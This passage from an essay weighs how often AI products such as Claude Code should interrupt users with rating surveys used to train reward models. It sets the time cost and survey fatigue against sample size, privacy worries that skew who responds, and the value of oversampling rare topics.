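When the purpose is to train or test a reward model, most of the benefit goes to other users and a single reply has little effect, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to the whole survey. Suppose a company wants 400 replies, half of the people it asks respond, and each question takes ten seconds. It has to interrupt 800 people, for a total of about 133 minutes. If the survey has a 5% chance of stopping an update that would waste one minute in each of 100,000 conversations, the expected saving is 5,000 minutes. At Kuaishou's response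 rate of 2%, the company would have to interrupt 20,000 people, for a total of more than 3,300 minutes. The survey would still satisfy the rule, but with so few people responding, the results would be hard to trust.

The rule is a reason to ask rarely once the system has a few hundred replies. Going from 100 replies to 400 cuts the margin of error by about 4 points, while going from 400 to 1,600 cuts it by only 2 and takes four times as many additional replies.

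A question also interrupts people, on top of the seconds it takes to answer. Kuaishou rarely shows its survey because it interrupts viewing. A Claude Code user asked in jmward01's *Bug Report* for a way to turn off the session survey because "It's distracting." One complaint can't show how common this feeling is, especially since it was volunteered. Anthropic provides a setting to turn the survey off, but users annoyed enough to do so are missing from every later sample.

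People also start to ignore questions they see too often. Claude Code's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after dozens of permission requests, and a rating prompt has much less at stake. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues expect tired labellers to give worse answers later in a session, though they knew of no study that had measured this in reinforcement learning. They recommend considering the order of questions, because in a fixed order the same items would always come last and get the worst answers.

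Some people keep quiet to protect their privacy. Key Discussions' *Don't even "Dismiss" the "How is Claude doing this session?" prompt*, a post on a personal blog, warns that pressing the button may share the conversation. Anthropic says the survey records only the rating. But a user who believes the warning will leave the survey untouched, so a mistaken belief about privacy can bias the sample. Stating next to the question what the survey collects would take almost no effort.

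There are also good reasons to ask more often. An overall sample of 400 gives little information about rare uses. If 5% of conversations are about personal advice, the sample will contain about 20 of them, and the margin of error for that topic will be around 20 points. Designers can ask about rare topics more often and give each of those replies less weight in the total. Surveys also go out of date as the system and people's standards change, which is presumably one reason Meta asks every day.

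A product with millions of users can ask thousands of people a day while asking each person only once or twice a year, and it can put the effort it saves into getting replies from those it does ask. A household robot has to put every question to the same few people, so it should keep its questions for decisions where a wrong guess would have serious consequences and accept not knowing what its owners thought of most of the rest.
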